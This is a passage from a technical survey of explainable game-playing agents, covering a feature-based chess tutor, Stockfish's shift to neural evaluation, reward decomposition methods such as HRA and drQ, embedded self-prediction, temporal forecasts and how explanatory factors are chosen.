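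Some rules remove comments. For instance, both back ranks weaken by 12 points, so the changes cancel out and the tutor drops them. Other rules choose wording to suit the position. A change in the feature for bishops and pawns on the same colour can mean that a player freed a bad bishop by moving pawns, or that the bishop has left the board. If the bishop is gone, the tutor comments "Bad Bishop was exchanged" rather than saying that the bishop improved.

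The most useful rules combine several small features into one concept. If Black has two bishops, one rule adds the values for their position, mobility, effect on the centre, contribution to king safety and bonus as a pair. If the sum is −65 or lower, the tutor comments that Black has an active bishop pair. The bishops might reach this threshold because they are very mobile or because they guard the king from good squares, and they can reach it even if one of the values counts against them. The tutor does not tell the player which values contributed most, although Sadikov and colleagues note that this would be easy to add.

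For 16...Ra7, another rule adds the changes for White's knight outposts and centralization. The sum is −21, beyond the rule's threshold of −14, so the tutor comments that White no longer has a strong knight. The final version lists this as a gain for Black, along with improved pawn structure and more active pieces. It lists Black's loss of the bishop pair and White's improved bishop as drawbacks.

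This is much easier to read, but it leaves out king tropism, the largest change in the table. Under the relevant rule, the tutor mentions an initiative against a king only if king tropism and king safety together change by more than 60, and they didn't. Guid defends the omission, arguing that Black's king may never have been in danger and that it is better to say nothing than to make a false comment.

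The drawback is that the comment no longer accounts for the evaluation. Of the changes in the table, it mentions the pawn structure and the knight, which are together worth 48 points to Black, and the bishops, which are worth 42 points to White. Counting only these changes, Black's margin falls from 39 points to 6. The comment also mentions better piece activity, but the rule for piece activity uses two measures that are not in the table.

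The second published example comes from a 1991 game between Nigel Short and Jan Timman. Short declined to win a pawn, and the grandmaster John Nunn approved because Black would have had good development and active bishops in return. The tutor recommends taking the pawn, but comments that Black gains the bishop pair and improves the bishops. From these comments, a student can see that the tutor identifies much the same advantages and disadvantages as Nunn but weighs them differently.

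### When the end of the line gives the wrong reason

The method has particular trouble with bad moves. After a mistake, the engine looks for the best play by both sides, and that play may replace the resulting weakness with a different one before the line ends.

Sadikov and colleagues describe a case in which White makes a poor pawn move that gives a black knight a strong outpost. Later in the line, Black exchanges this knight for a bishop, which breaks up White's bishop pair and doubles White's pawns. The tutor, which compares only the two ends of the line, would comment that the pawn move allows Black to eliminate the bishop pair and weaken White's pawns. That is true if the game follows the line, but a teacher would point to the outpost. The student may never see the damage the tutor describes, since either player can choose different moves.

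Stopping earlier would solve this case but could cut off the point of a longer plan. The right length also depends on the reader, since a strong player may understand the idea from one move while a weaker player may need to see the whole line. Sadikov and colleagues left the question of where to stop to future work, and it was still unsolved in Guid's version.

Guid's new analysis of 16...Ra7 shows that the tutor's comments depend on the searched line. Crafty now scored the move at −0.11 and Shirov's 16...Nc5 at 0.00, narrowing the gap from 0.44 to 0.11. The expected line also changed. Most of the comments stayed the same, but the one about White's improved bishop disappeared. White's bishops gained only 3 points for mobility in the new line, while the rule published in 2007 required 12.

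Guid also removed the last move by each player from the line, because an engine can overlook tactics just beyond the point where its search stops. The differences then come from an earlier position than the one that gave the move its score, so they may not add up to the engine's preference. In this example, the shortened line ends in a position that is not very quiet, because a black pawn has just attacked White's bishop and the bishop's retreat is in the part that Guid removed.

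Press and Golubev rely less on a single line by letting Stockfish branch into several plausible continuations. They collect twelve quiet positions after each of the two moves they compare and look for motifs that separate the two groups. A knight outpost that disappears in one continuation can survive in others. But Stockfish plays at least six moves, counting both players, before they collect any positions, so their method can still miss a weakness that good play always trades away early.

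The evidence for the tutor itself consists of examples. Sadikov and colleagues did not test whether students learned from the comments or whether strong players agreed with them. Three years later, Guid wrote that the value of the approach "still has to be proven".

### How engines lost their named features

The tutor needs an engine that adds up named features, which the strongest engines no longer do. Stockfish's developers added a neural network called NNUE (efficiently updatable neural network) on 6 August 2020. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, the older evaluation used chess concepts hand-written by experts, while the network uses "basic inputs". The network raised Stockfish's Elo rating by more than 80 points. Stockfish 12, released the following month, used the network by default but kept the older evaluation available.

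For almost three years, users could compare the two evaluations. Sobczyk (2021) printed both for one position in *Dev Builds » 20210619-0957*. The older evaluation has thirteen named terms. In its middlegame scoring, for example, White gains 0.83 from mobility and loses 0.79 to Black's passed pawns. Overall, it puts Black ahead by 1.00. The network puts White ahead by 1.54 and divides its score into two parts, with White 0.57 behind on "Material" and 2.12 ahead on "Positional". A tutor that read the thirteen terms would explain why Black stood better, although the network favoured White.

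The developers removed the older evaluation from the code in July 2023. In a message printed in Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation*, they explained that it made up about a quarter of the program and that they had once hoped it would give the network useful inputs. By then, Stockfish used it only in positions where a large material advantage had almost decided the game, and removing it weakened the program by about 2 Elo points. The first official release without it was Stockfish 16.1, in February 2024.

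Recent versions of Stockfish have brought some recognisable chess ideas back as inputs. Stockfish 18 gave the network information about threatened pieces, and Stockfish 19, from September 2026, added features for pairs of pawns. The network still combines these inputs into one evaluation, so a tutor cannot tell from the evaluation how much the threats or the pawns contributed.

### Later commentary programs

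One way around the problem is to keep a separate set of named features for the commentary. Chesslablab, an open-source chess tutor, uses Stockfish to find a good move and its own features to explain it. Fritz still has its beginner's feature, which according to ChessBase's *The position tutor* runs on its own engine and gives text instead of a score. Explanations like these are post hoc, because the features they mention are not the ones Stockfish used to choose its move.

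Other researchers generate the text with neural networks. *Automated Chess Commentator Powered by Neural Chess Engine* (2019) presents a neural engine trained together with separate text generators for descriptions, comparisons and plans. In *Improving Chess Commentaries by Combining Language Models with Symbolic Reasoning Engines* (2022), tags from the neural engine Leela guide what a language model writes. The system in *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models* (2024) divides the work more like the tutor does. It extracts chess concepts from an expert neural network and leaves the wording to a language model. Its commentary matched or surpassed human commentary in quality.

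How much a language model has to work out for itself depends on what it is given. *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (2026) includes two sets of instructions for describing a strategy to another player. One supplies the engine's best moves and the opponent's possible replies, so the model has to work out the ideas behind them. The other supplies a list of concepts behind the correct strategy, so the model mainly has to put them into clear prose, as the tutor's rules did.

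*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) describes QUEEN, a system that plays chess and explains its moves by connecting a Leela network to a small language model. QUEEN writes out its chosen move, the line it expects and its reasons. During training, it analyses the positions after its most promising moves, combines those analyses into an explanation of the current position, and learns to produce such explanations directly. Like the tutor, QUEEN uses future positions to explain the current one, but it carries the information back as text instead of as changes in features.

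After seven rounds of this training, QUEEN reached an estimated rating of 2697, close to the median grandmaster's 2730 in fast games on the website Lichess. Bhaskar and colleagues judge its explanations by the strength of its moves, its accuracy on tactical puzzles and a language model's assessment of the prose. A coherent paragraph can still give the wrong reason for a strong move, and QUEEN's text doesn't list weighted changes that a reader could add up to check that reason.

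## Predicting each factor's change over the rest of the game

The chess tutor takes its factor changes from a single predicted line, so its comments can change whenever the line does. Another option is to train an agent to predict how much of each factor will follow a move, averaged over the many ways the game could continue. Agents already predict reward this way when they estimate action values, and researchers have extended this to several named quantities at once.

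### Splitting the reward into types

If a car in a racing game swerves, its action value doesn't show whether it swerved to get closer to the goal or to avoid an obstacle. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, deal with this by dividing the reward into named types, such as progress and crashes. The agent learns a separate action value for each type. If the reward is the sum of its types, the action value is a sum too:

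Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Qₙ(s, a)

Many games already have rewards of this kind. For example, one agent for the strategy game Dota 2 received a reward built from more than ten quantities, including kills, deaths and net worth. Ordinary training adds these together before the agent receives them, so the agent never learns which type a reward came from.

To explain why the agent prefers move a to move b, one subtracts the values type by type:

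Δ₁ = Q₁(s, a) − Q₁(s, b), and so on for each type

Juozapaitis and colleagues call this list of differences a reward difference explanation and draw it as a bar chart. Every weight is 1, so the bars add up exactly to the agent's preference. Saulières counts ten works that explain a move by its expected rewards, and eight of them use reward decomposition.

### Why every part must assume the same future

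Each part of the action value is a forecast, so it depends on how the agent will play later in the game. The parts only make sense together if they are all based on the same later play. An earlier method, the Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA), does not meet this condition.

van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, designed HRA to speed up learning, not to explain moves. In one of their tests, an agent collects fruit on a grid, and HRA learns a separate value for each of the ten places where fruit can appear. Each value depends on only a few features of the grid, which makes it easier to learn than the total. HRA also scored higher than humans at Ms. Pac-Man.

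After each move, HRA adjusts the value of reward type c towards

r_c + γ × (the highest value of Q_c among the next moves)

where r_c is the reward of that type that the agent has just received, and γ is the discount factor, a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The value for gold therefore assumes that the agent will do whatever is best for gold from the next move onwards, while the value for treasure assumes that it will do whatever is best for treasure. No single agent can do both. van Seijen and colleagues acknowledge that acting on the sum of these values does not generally lead to the best play.

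Juozapaitis and colleagues show this failing badly in CliffWorld, a small grid with cliffs, gold, a monster and two treasures. Gold is worth 10 points and the larger treasure 15, and reaching a treasure ends the game. When HRA's agent stood directly below the treasure, it should have moved up, but it moved right, hit a wall, and stayed in that square until the game ended.

The separate values explain why. HRA predicted about the same treasure reward for every move, but it also predicted some gold for each of the three moves that didn't end the game. After bumping into the wall, the agent could still collect the gold according to one value and still take the treasure according to the other. With the discount factor of 0.99 used in this test, waiting one turn lowers the value of the treasure from 15 to 14.85, so a forecast of 0.16 points of gold is enough to make waiting look better. The agent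 faces the same choice on its next turn and waits again.

HRA's bars add up to its preference, so they are sound, and they correctly show that the agent stayed because of the gold. But they are wrong as forecasts, since the agent will never collect that gold. Someone who read them as the agent's plan would expect it to head for the cliffs.

Juozapaitis and colleagues fix this with decomposed reward Q-learning (drQ), which adapts an earlier method for teams of agents. Before updating any of the values, drQ finds the next move with the highest total across all reward types. It then adjusts every value towards

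r_c + γ × Q_c(next state, that move)

In the square below the treasure, drQ's best next move after hitting the wall is to go up and take the treasure. This move earns no gold, so the predicted gold disappears.

They also tested a third method, drSARSA, which updates each value using the next move the agent actually makes during training. Some of these moves are random so that the agent explores, so drSARSA's values describe how the agent plays while exploring rather than how it plays after training. Exploring less would not solve this, because an explanation also needs accurate values for inferior moves, and the agent must try those moves to learn what they lead to.

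| Method | Next move assumed when updating a value | What the values predict |
|---|---|---|
| HRA | The best move for that reward type alone | A different way of playing for each type |
| drSARSA | The move made in training, which may be random | The agent's play while it explores |
| drQ | The move with the highest total | The agent's play after training |

In CliffWorld, neural-network versions of drQ and drSARSA both learned the best route. Their separate values came very close to the true ones, while HRA's remained far from them. Juozapaitis and colleagues could calculate the true values exactly because the grid is small. These results are averages over five training runs.

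Juozapaitis and colleagues also proved that drQ's values converge to the correct ones, both in total and for each reward type. The proof covers agents that store a separate number for every move in every state. It assumes that the agent tries every such move infinitely often during training and shrinks its adjustments at a suitable rate. Ordinary Q-learning, which drQ extends, needs the same conditions to converge. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, so their accuracy has to be checked by experiment.

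### What the separate values revealed in Lunar Lander

The same three methods learned to play Lunar Lander, a game where the agent fires a rocket's engines to land it on a pad. A safe landing earns 100 points and a crash loses 100. The game also gives small shaping rewards to guide learning, such as those for staying upright and getting closer to the pad.

The agent trained with HRA learned to crash. In one state just before a crash, it preferred doing nothing to firing the main engine, and the bars showed that doing nothing avoided penalties for fuel, speed and instability. The agents trained with drQ and drSARSA landed safely, but their bars showed that the shaping rewards for speed and distance decided the move even close to the pad, where avoiding a crash should have mattered most. An agent can land well because of rewards its designer meant only as training aids, and this may matter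 if it later faces a situation in which those rewards favor the wrong move.

The separate values also exposed a software problem. HRA predicted large positive totals for penalties, which can only be negative. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced this to the optimizer, the routine that adjusts the network. The optimizer had produced small positive values early in training, and later updates amplified them. Other rewards could easily have hidden the error in a single total.

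### The shortest list that justifies a move

A chart with ten or more bars is hard to take in. Juozapaitis and colleagues shorten it to a minimal sufficient explanation, which contains the fewest reasons for a move that together outweigh all the reasons against it. Here is an invented comparison between firing a rocket's main engine and doing nothing:

| Reward type | Difference |
|---|---|
| Safe landing | +6 |
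| Leg contact | +3 |
| Stable angle | +1 |
| Fuel | −4 |
| Distance from the pad | −2.5 |

The reasons against firing the engine total 6.5. Safe landing contributes only 6, so it isn't enough by itself, but adding leg contact brings the total in favor to 9. These two reasons are sufficient, so the explanation can leave out the stable angle.

A reader may then ask why safe landing wasn't enough. The method answers this by removing the smallest reason from the sufficient set, which leaves a total of 6, and finding the fewest reasons against the move that total more than 6. Fuel alone is worth 4, but fuel and distance together are worth 6.5, so the explanation includes both. If fuel had been worth 6.2 and distance 0.3, the explanation would have included only fuel.

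To find the sufficient set, the method adds the reasons in favour from largest to smallest and stops when their total exceeds the total against. A close decision may need every reason, in which case the explanation is no shorter than the full chart.

The same calculation would have improved the chess tutor's comment on 16...Ra7. The changes in White's favour total 72 hundredths of a pawn. King tropism (51) and pawn structure (27) are the only pair of changes that together outweigh them. A minimal sufficient explanation would therefore have had to include king tropism, which the tutor's rules removed.

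The short version shows which move the agent prefers, but not by how much. In the rocket example, the four reasons it includes add up to +2.5, while the actual preference is +3.5. It also relies on the agent's forecasts, even if they are wrong. For example, a minimal sufficient explanation of why HRA's agent stays below the treasure would include gold.

### Where reward types fall short

Reward decomposition can only separate components that the reward already contains. If a chess agent receives 1 for winning and 0 for losing, its reward has one component, so decomposing its action value returns the same value. *TalkToAgent* (2025) describes a system that uses a language model to rewrite an agent's reward code so that the code returns each component separately with a short name. This saves the designer some work but doesn't help if the reward has only one component.

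A large value can also have little effect on the agent's choice. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) measures a reward type's influence by how much the agent's action would change without it. A type that is expected to give a large reward whatever the agent does has almost no influence. In a reward difference explanation, such a type has a short bar, because its value is nearly the same for both moves. But someone who looks only at the values for the chosen move could easily mistake it for the main reason for that move.

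MacGlashan and colleagues extended reward decomposition to agents whose actions are continuous, such as how hard to push a robot's joint. Their first version performed significantly worse than an ordinary agent, which keeps two estimates of an action's value and uses the lower one to avoid overestimating. The first version chose the lower estimate separately for each reward type, which made the total too low. As with drQ, it worked better to choose by the total, using whichever estimate had the lower one. With this change and a training method that balances the reward types, the agent matched ordinary ones over eight tasks.

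The separate values also don't show what in the game they depend on. In the Atari game Gopher, an agent earns points by hitting the gopher and by filling holes. Its values may show that it moved to fill a hole, but not which parts of the screen led it to expect those points. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) raise this objection in *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* and train the agent to pick out the parts of the state that matter for each reward type.

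### Predicting any factor, not just rewards

Lin, Lam and Fern's method, embedded self-prediction, removes the need for a divided reward. It relies on general value functions, which apply the definition of an action value to any measurable quantity. If F is the amount of some factor that a move produces, its general value function is

Q_F(s, a) = the expected total of F₀ + γF₁ + γ²F₂ + …

where F₀ is the amount produced by the move a itself, F₁ the amount produced by the next move, and so on, with the agent following its own policy after the first move. If F is damage to a base, Q_F predicts the total future damage. If F is 1 whenever a cart is near the edge of its track and 0 otherwise, Q_F predicts how long the cart will spend there. If F is the change in a rocket's speed at each step, Q_F predicts how much the speed will change in the long run.

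The discount factor γ controls how far ahead these totals reach. When γ is 0.99, an event 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its full amount. When γ is 0, the totals include only the move's immediate effects, which is close to what Cyclone uses.

An embedded self-prediction agent has two neural networks. The prediction network takes the state and a move and outputs a general value function for every factor. The combining network takes only those predictions and turns them into an action value:

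Q(s, a) = C(Q_F(s, a))

Anything the agent uses to choose a move must therefore pass through the factor predictions. Lin and colleagues point out that reward decomposition is a special case in which the factors are the reward types and C adds them up.

Training is circular, because the predictions depend on how the agent will play, and how it plays depends on the predictions. Lin and colleagues handle this as drQ does. For each recorded move, the agent finds the next move with the highest action value. It adjusts the factor predictions towards what the recorded move produced plus the discounted predictions for that next move, and adjusts the action value in the same way using rewards. To keep these targets steady, it calculates them with older copies of both networks, which it updates periodically or very gradually.

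Training uses errors in the action value to update only the combining network. If those errors also updated the prediction network, its output for "damage to the top base" might become whatever number led to better moves, and the label used in explanations would no longer describe it.

### Keeping the sum exact when factors interact

A sound explanation needs weights that make the factor changes add up exactly to the agent's preference. In a simple weighted sum like Cyclone's, the agent's own weights do this. But the combining network can let factors interact, for example by making attackers count for more when the king is exposed, and then the weights have to come from somewhere else.

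Lin and colleagues get them from integrated gradients, a method that others developed to measure how much each input contributes to a network's output. The method starts from the factor predictions for the rejected move and changes them gradually, in a straight line, into those for the chosen move. Along the way, it measures how much the action value responds to a small change in each factor. The average response is that factor's weight:

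Wᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂C/∂xᵢ dα, measured at x = Q_F(s, b) + α(Q_F(s, a) − Q_F(s, b))

As a made-up example, suppose the action value is the number of attackers multiplied by the exposure of the enemy king. The rejected move leads to 1 attacker and an exposure of 1, so its value is 1. The chosen move leads to 3 attackers and an exposure of 2, so its value is 6. The explanation has to account for the difference of 5.

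An extra attacker is worth 1.5 on average, because its value equals the king's exposure, which rises from 1 to 2 along the line. An extra unit of exposure is worth 2 on average, because its value equals the number of attackers, which rises from 1 to 3.

| Factor | Change | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | +2 | 1.5 | +3 |
| King exposure | +1 | 2 | +2 |
| Total | | | +5 |

Measuring the weights only at the rejected move would give a total of 3, and measuring them only at the chosen move would give 7. Averaging them along the whole line gives the correct total.

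These weights apply only to this comparison. If the rejected move had led to 1 attacker and an exposure of 3, an attacker would have had a weight of 2.5.

There are other equally sound ways to divide the total. If the attackers arrive first and the king becomes exposed afterwards, the attackers contribute 2 and the exposure 3. In the opposite order, the attackers contribute 4 and the exposure 1. Both divisions add up to 5, as does the one from the straight line. The straight line is a reasonable compromise, but when factors interact strongly, their order of importance in an explanation depends partly on the choice to use it. Lin and colleagues approximate the average with 30 steps along the line, so their totals are very close to the agent's preference but not exactly equal to it.

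They then shorten the result to a minimal sufficient explanation, using the weighted contributions in place of the differences in reward.

### What the convergence theorem assumes

Because of the circular training, it isn't obvious that an embedded self-prediction agent will ever settle on good play. Lin and colleagues prove that a simplified version does. Its policy converges to the best one, and its factor predictions come as close as desired to the true totals for that policy. The theorem depends on several assumptions:

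- The agent stores its predictions and action values in tables instead of neural networks.
- Training meets the usual conditions for Q-learning, including trying every move in every state infinitely often.
- The factors are expressive enough. If two moves have factor totals that share an entry in the table of action values, they must also deserve the same action value. Lin and colleagues call this Bellman sufficiency.
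- The rule that assigns factor totals to table entries is locally consistent, which means that a small enough change in the totals never changes the entry.
- The agent waits long enough between updates to the copies it uses for its targets. Whether the result holds if it updates them after every move is an open problem.

Bellman sufficiency is the hardest of these conditions to meet in a real game. Suppose a chess agent's only factors are the pieces each side will capture. Two moves may lead to the same captures even though only one forces checkmate. The table has one entry for both moves, so it can't store the right value for each, and the theorem no longer applies.

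Local consistency is also too strong to hold for every possible list of numbers if the rule has more than one table entry. For example, with rounding, the natural way to build such a table, a tiny change in the totals near a rounding boundary changes the entry. The proof uses local consistency only at the totals that training approaches, so the condition can reasonably be read as requiring that none of these totals lie exactly on a boundary.

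The agents that Lin and colleagues tested use neural networks, so the theorem doesn't cover them. Most deep reinforcement learning methods lack such a guarantee, and only experiments can show whether this one works.

### Performance in three games

Lin and colleagues trained agents on three games, with ten training runs for each agent:

- Lunar Lander, with factors such as speed, tilt, fuel use and safe landing.
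- CartPole, in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. The game ends if the pole falls too far or the cart leaves the track.
- Tug of War, a two-player strategy game they built in StarCraft II. Each player has a base in each of two lanes and buys buildings that produce three types of unit. A player wins by destroying either enemy base. If nobody has done so after 40 waves of units, the player whose base has the lowest health loses.

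The experiments compared embedded self-prediction with DQN, a standard method that learns action values with a neural network. One DQN agent had the same two-network structure but was not trained to predict the factors. Another had only the combining network, which took the game's state directly as input.

In Lunar Lander and CartPole, all the agents learned in about the same time and performed about equally well by the end of training. In Tug of War, one self-prediction agent used 17 factors, mostly the damage that each type of unit would do to each base. It won almost all its games against the opponent it trained with, and its results were steadier than the other agents'. An agent with 131 factors, including surviving units and future income, also did at least as well as DQN.

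The DQN agent that had to pass all its information through 17 numbers, without being trained to predict factors, never learned to play Tug of War. With 131 numbers it did learn, though more slowly than the self-prediction agent. Lin and colleagues suspect that 17 numbers were too few. If so, training the network to make the numbers represent specific factors made 17 enough. At least in this game, predicting named factors seems to have helped the agent learn, as well as helping people understand it.

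Lin and colleagues checked the forecasts by repeatedly playing games out from a set of test states and comparing the actual factor totals with the predicted ones. The average error was small by the end of training in all three games. In CartPole, the error started low because the agent dropped the pole at once, leaving almost nothing to predict, and it rose sharply before falling.

The test states came from the agent's own games, so these averages provide little information about situations it rarely reaches. Individual forecasts could also be impossible. For example, the agent with 131 factors predicted negative numbers of surviving units.

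### Two flaws that the explanations exposed

Many of the explanations made sense. In one Lunar Lander state, the rocket was falling fast and rotating clockwise. The agent preferred the main engine to the left engine, which would have made the rotation worse, and the minimal sufficient explanation for this preference contained only the safe landing factor. The agent preferred the main engine to doing nothing because of speed alone.

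In CartPole, Lin and colleagues compared a state with its mirror image. When the cart was close to the right edge and moving right, the agent pushed it left, mainly because of the cart's position. In the mirror image, the agent should have pushed the cart right, but it pushed left again, towards the nearby edge. The explanation showed that this choice was based mainly on the pole's angle. Lin and colleagues conclude that the agent hadn't learned how dangerous the left edge was, presumably because it had rarely been there in training.

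In Tug of War, an agent with 17 factors faced an opponent it hadn't trained against. A large enemy force was attacking its bottom base. The agent had 1,500 minerals, enough to defend, but it added only one building in the bottom lane and lost the base. The explanation showed that the agent preferred this move to a stronger defence mainly because of the damage it predicted Baneling units would later do in the top lane. The agent also predicted that the stronger defence would protect the bottom base, so its forecasts included the danger, but it gave more value to the future attack. Lin and colleagues found that the agent had probably never lost this way to its training opponent, and recommend training with more varied opponents. Their appendix describes a similar loss, in which the agent prepared an attack in the bottom lane while the enemy destroyed its top base.

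In each case, the bad move was visible without any explanation, but the explanation narrowed down the cause. A wrong forecast and a wrong valuation need different fixes, and an ordinary action value doesn't show which one occurred.

The evidence still consists of examples that Lin and colleagues selected and interpreted themselves. They admit that the reasons for some smaller preferences may be arbitrary, but suggest a sensible interpretation anyway. Atrey and colleagues found the same habit among researchers who used saliency maps. Embedded self-prediction limits this habit because the bars must add up and anyone can test the forecasts by playing the game out. Lin and colleagues did not test whether other people found the explanations useful, although later researchers ran such studies with reward bars.

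### Showing when each outcome will happen

A factor's predicted total change over the rest of the game doesn't show when the change will happen. An agent that expects to lose a base in two turns can make almost the same forecast as one that expects to lose it in twenty. In *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2024) had the agent predict each of its next several rewards instead of only their total.

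*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues, 2025) extends this to any outcome. The method predicts the expected amount of the outcome at each future step up to a chosen limit. If the outcome is an event, the prediction is the probability that it will happen at that step. Adding up these predictions, with later ones discounted, gives the general value function.

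The method first learns totals for different numbers of steps, then subtracts each total from the next. Suppose, with no discounting, that a taxi is expected to make 0.1 pickups in its first four steps and 0.8 in its first five. The probability of a pickup at the fifth step is then 0.7. Learning totals makes this subtraction necessary, but it lets the method use records of play that differ from the agent's normal choices. An explanation needs such records to cover the moves the agent rejected.

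Ruggeri and colleagues tested the method on a taxi that must collect a passenger and deliver them without running out of fuel. Each attempt to drive uses one unit of fuel and has a 10% chance of getting stuck in traffic. With 10 units of fuel, the agent was likely to pick up the passenger at step 4 or 5 and deliver them around step 10. With 9 units, it was likely to refuel first and not reach the passenger until about step 18. These predictions show that one unit of fuel changes the agent's plan, while the action values would only show that having less fuel is worse.

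Another example compares two first moves. Driving south leads quickly to the passenger but carries about a 50% chance of running out of fuel at step 6. Driving east leads to the petrol station first. The agent prefers south despite this risk because the forecast for the eastern route shows a similar risk one step earlier, along with higher costs for driving and refuelling.

Ruggeri and colleagues calculated the true probabilities and found that the forecasts' typical error was below 0.025 for every event over ten training runs. They conclude that the explanations are reliable, but the largest errors are a reason for caution. Depending on the event, the worst errors averaged between 0.12 and 0.28 for moves the agent would choose, and between 0.21 and 0.78 for moves it would reject. A contrastive explanation always needs a forecast for a rejected move, so it can occasionally be badly wrong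 about that move.

The time limit can also leave out much of the total. By Ruggeri and colleagues' formula, a limit of 30 steps with a discount factor of 0.99 can omit up to 74 from the total for an outcome that never exceeds 1 per step. This is harmless if the game ends soon, as the taxi game usually does, but a chess or strategy game may be decided much later.

Unlike embedded self-prediction, temporal policy decomposition works with an agent that has already been trained, and the agent doesn't use the forecasts to choose its moves. The forecasts describe what is likely to happen after a move, which may differ from what the agent's action values imply. In the mirrored CartPole state, an accurate forecast would show the cart leaving the track, which would reveal the mistake but not the agent's reason for making it. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley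 Values* (2025) similarly distinguishes explaining what an agent will achieve from explaining a prediction of what it will achieve.

*What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020) keeps forecasts closer to the agent's own estimates. As the agent learns its action values, it also learns to predict which states and actions will follow each move. The method guarantees mathematically that these predictions are consistent with the action values, even when those values are wrong. In blackjack, a poorly trained agent and a well-trained one predict different endings to the game if they take another card.

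### Forecasts based on real football matches

Researchers have also used factor forecasts to value the moves of human players. Ide, Someya and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football*, studied 95 matches from Japan's J1 League. Their model values passes, shots, runs and defensive actions by all 22 players. For each action, it predicts future totals for three quantities and adds them up with fixed weights:

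- the value of shots, with a weight of 1.0
- an adjustment for losing possession without a shot, with a weight of −0.5
- time with the ball in the attacking third of the pitch, with a weight of 0.2

This is a weighted sum like Cyclone's, but it uses forecasts for the rest of the possession instead of immediate effects. Ide and colleagues chose the weights by judgement. A coach who cares more about keeping the ball can change them and see at once how the ranking of actions changes.

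The new ranking has a limitation similar to HRA's. The model learned its forecasts from what players actually did next, so they still reflect the original style of play after the weights change. They don't account for the different passes that a team that valued possession more would make later on. Ide and colleagues therefore describe changing the weights as a sensitivity analysis, which checks how much the ranking depends on the weights, rather than a prediction of how a team with other priorities would play.

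An earlier type of model, given the same description of the game, rated running forward as the best choice in 99.21% of situations for attackers without the ball. The new model rated no single direction best in more than 17.63% of them. This is more believable, but the two models differ in several ways, so it's unclear which change was responsible. The variety also doesn't show that the recommended runs are good. Teams with higher average action values tended to create better chances over the season, but the correlation was only 0.29 across 20 teams, which could easily be a coincidence.

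## How the factors are chosen

Ide and colleagues' football model values every action by three quantities that the researchers chose themselves. All the methods described so far start from such a list, and their explanations can use only the factors on it. If a list for chess leaves out king safety, no explanation will mention it, however much it influences the agent's moves.

### Where the lists come from

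An obvious way to choose the factors is to ask players. Intermediate Hanabi players suggested Cyclone's twelve factors, and Kantack and colleagues describe the list as the result of introspection and trial and error. This method takes little more than the players' time and produces factors in familiar terms. But players can't always describe how they play. The first guesses at Cyclone's weights, for example, were poor. People who misjudge how much a factor matters may also leave one out, and Kantack and colleagues warn that their list could lack something crucial.

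Lin and colleagues took most of their factors from variables and rewards that their games already defined, so they didn't need to ask anyone. This takes even less work, and the program can measure such factors exactly. But it misses any idea that no variable records. For example, a chess program stores where every piece stands, but not whether a position is cramped.

Professional game commentary is another possible source of factors. In *The Shoutcasters, the Game Enthusiasts, and the AI*, Penney, Dodge and colleagues (2021) studied 16 professional commentators on the strategy game StarCraft II, using one game from each of ten tournament matches. The researchers sorted 1,024 explanations by the question each one answered. Of these, 595 described what was happening and only 27 explained why a player had done something. Penney and colleagues attribute this to time pressure, because to explain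 why, a commentator has to connect the present to earlier events while the game continues.

Commentary supplies few ready-made reasons, but it does show which quantities experts watch. The commentators judged a new base by its distance from the opponent, and a player's strategy by how early certain buildings went up. They usually gave exact numbers for workers (46 exact mentions and 12 vague ones) but often described armies as "a lot" or "too much", so a researcher has to decide how much that is. The analysis is also slow. Two researchers independently sorted the same third of the explanations to check that they agreed before dividing up the rest. Commentary also covers mostly human play, and even very experienced players and commentators had trouble understanding some of the unconventional moves of AlphaStar, a program that beat professional players.

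With a shared bank of concepts, researchers don't have to define factors from scratch for each game. *General Board Game Concepts* (Piette, Stephenson and colleagues, 2021) describes 428 concepts for Ludii, a program that runs board games from short written descriptions. Ludii detects some concepts from the description alone and others, such as a capture made by hopping over a piece, from the moves. For concepts that depend on how a game usually goes, Piette and colleagues ran each game 10,000 times with random moves. In the Havannah games, 73% of wins came from forming a loop and 27% from connecting regions of the board, but competent players might produce quite different figures.

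Many of these concepts describe a game's rules or equipment rather than a position. Among the nine sample concepts that Piette and colleagues print, chess, shogi and xiangqi differ only in the number of places where a piece can stand. That number can't explain why one chess move is better than another. Piette and colleagues suggest explaining an agent's play by looking for links between the concepts in its moves and those in the positions where it makes them, but they did not test this.

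Language models can now write such lists, as they did for Press and Golubev's chess motifs, and they can also write the definitions. A hand-written definition of even a simple concept like "left" may not suit another game, so *GRAIL* (2026) describes a system in which a language model drafts a definition of each concept to guide the agent's training. This saves programmers time, but someone still has to check that the definitions match what players mean. Because language models learn chess largely from human writing, their lists will probably omit much of what people overlook.

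### Policies that use only named concepts

A list of factors says most about an agent that has nothing else to go on. A concept-based policy meets this condition by choosing its move in two steps. A concept predictor g turns the state s into values for a set of named concepts, and a policy π picks the move from those values alone:

move = π(g(s))

In the video game Pong, where each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball, one concept might be "the ball is above my paddle". The concepts usually describe the present state, so an explanation takes the form "the ball is above the paddle, so move up". If the agent makes a bad move, a person can check whether one of the concepts was wrong and correct it. Cyclone and the embedded self-prediction agents also choose moves using only named quantities, but those quantities describe what a move will do.

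Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built agents of this kind for nine Atari games. They call them SCoBots, short for Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents. A SCoBot chooses its move in three steps:

1. An object extractor lists the objects on the screen, with properties such as position and size.
2. A fixed set of functions computes relations from these, such as the distance between two objects or the speed of one.
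3. A decision tree picks a move from the results by asking a series of yes-or-no questions.

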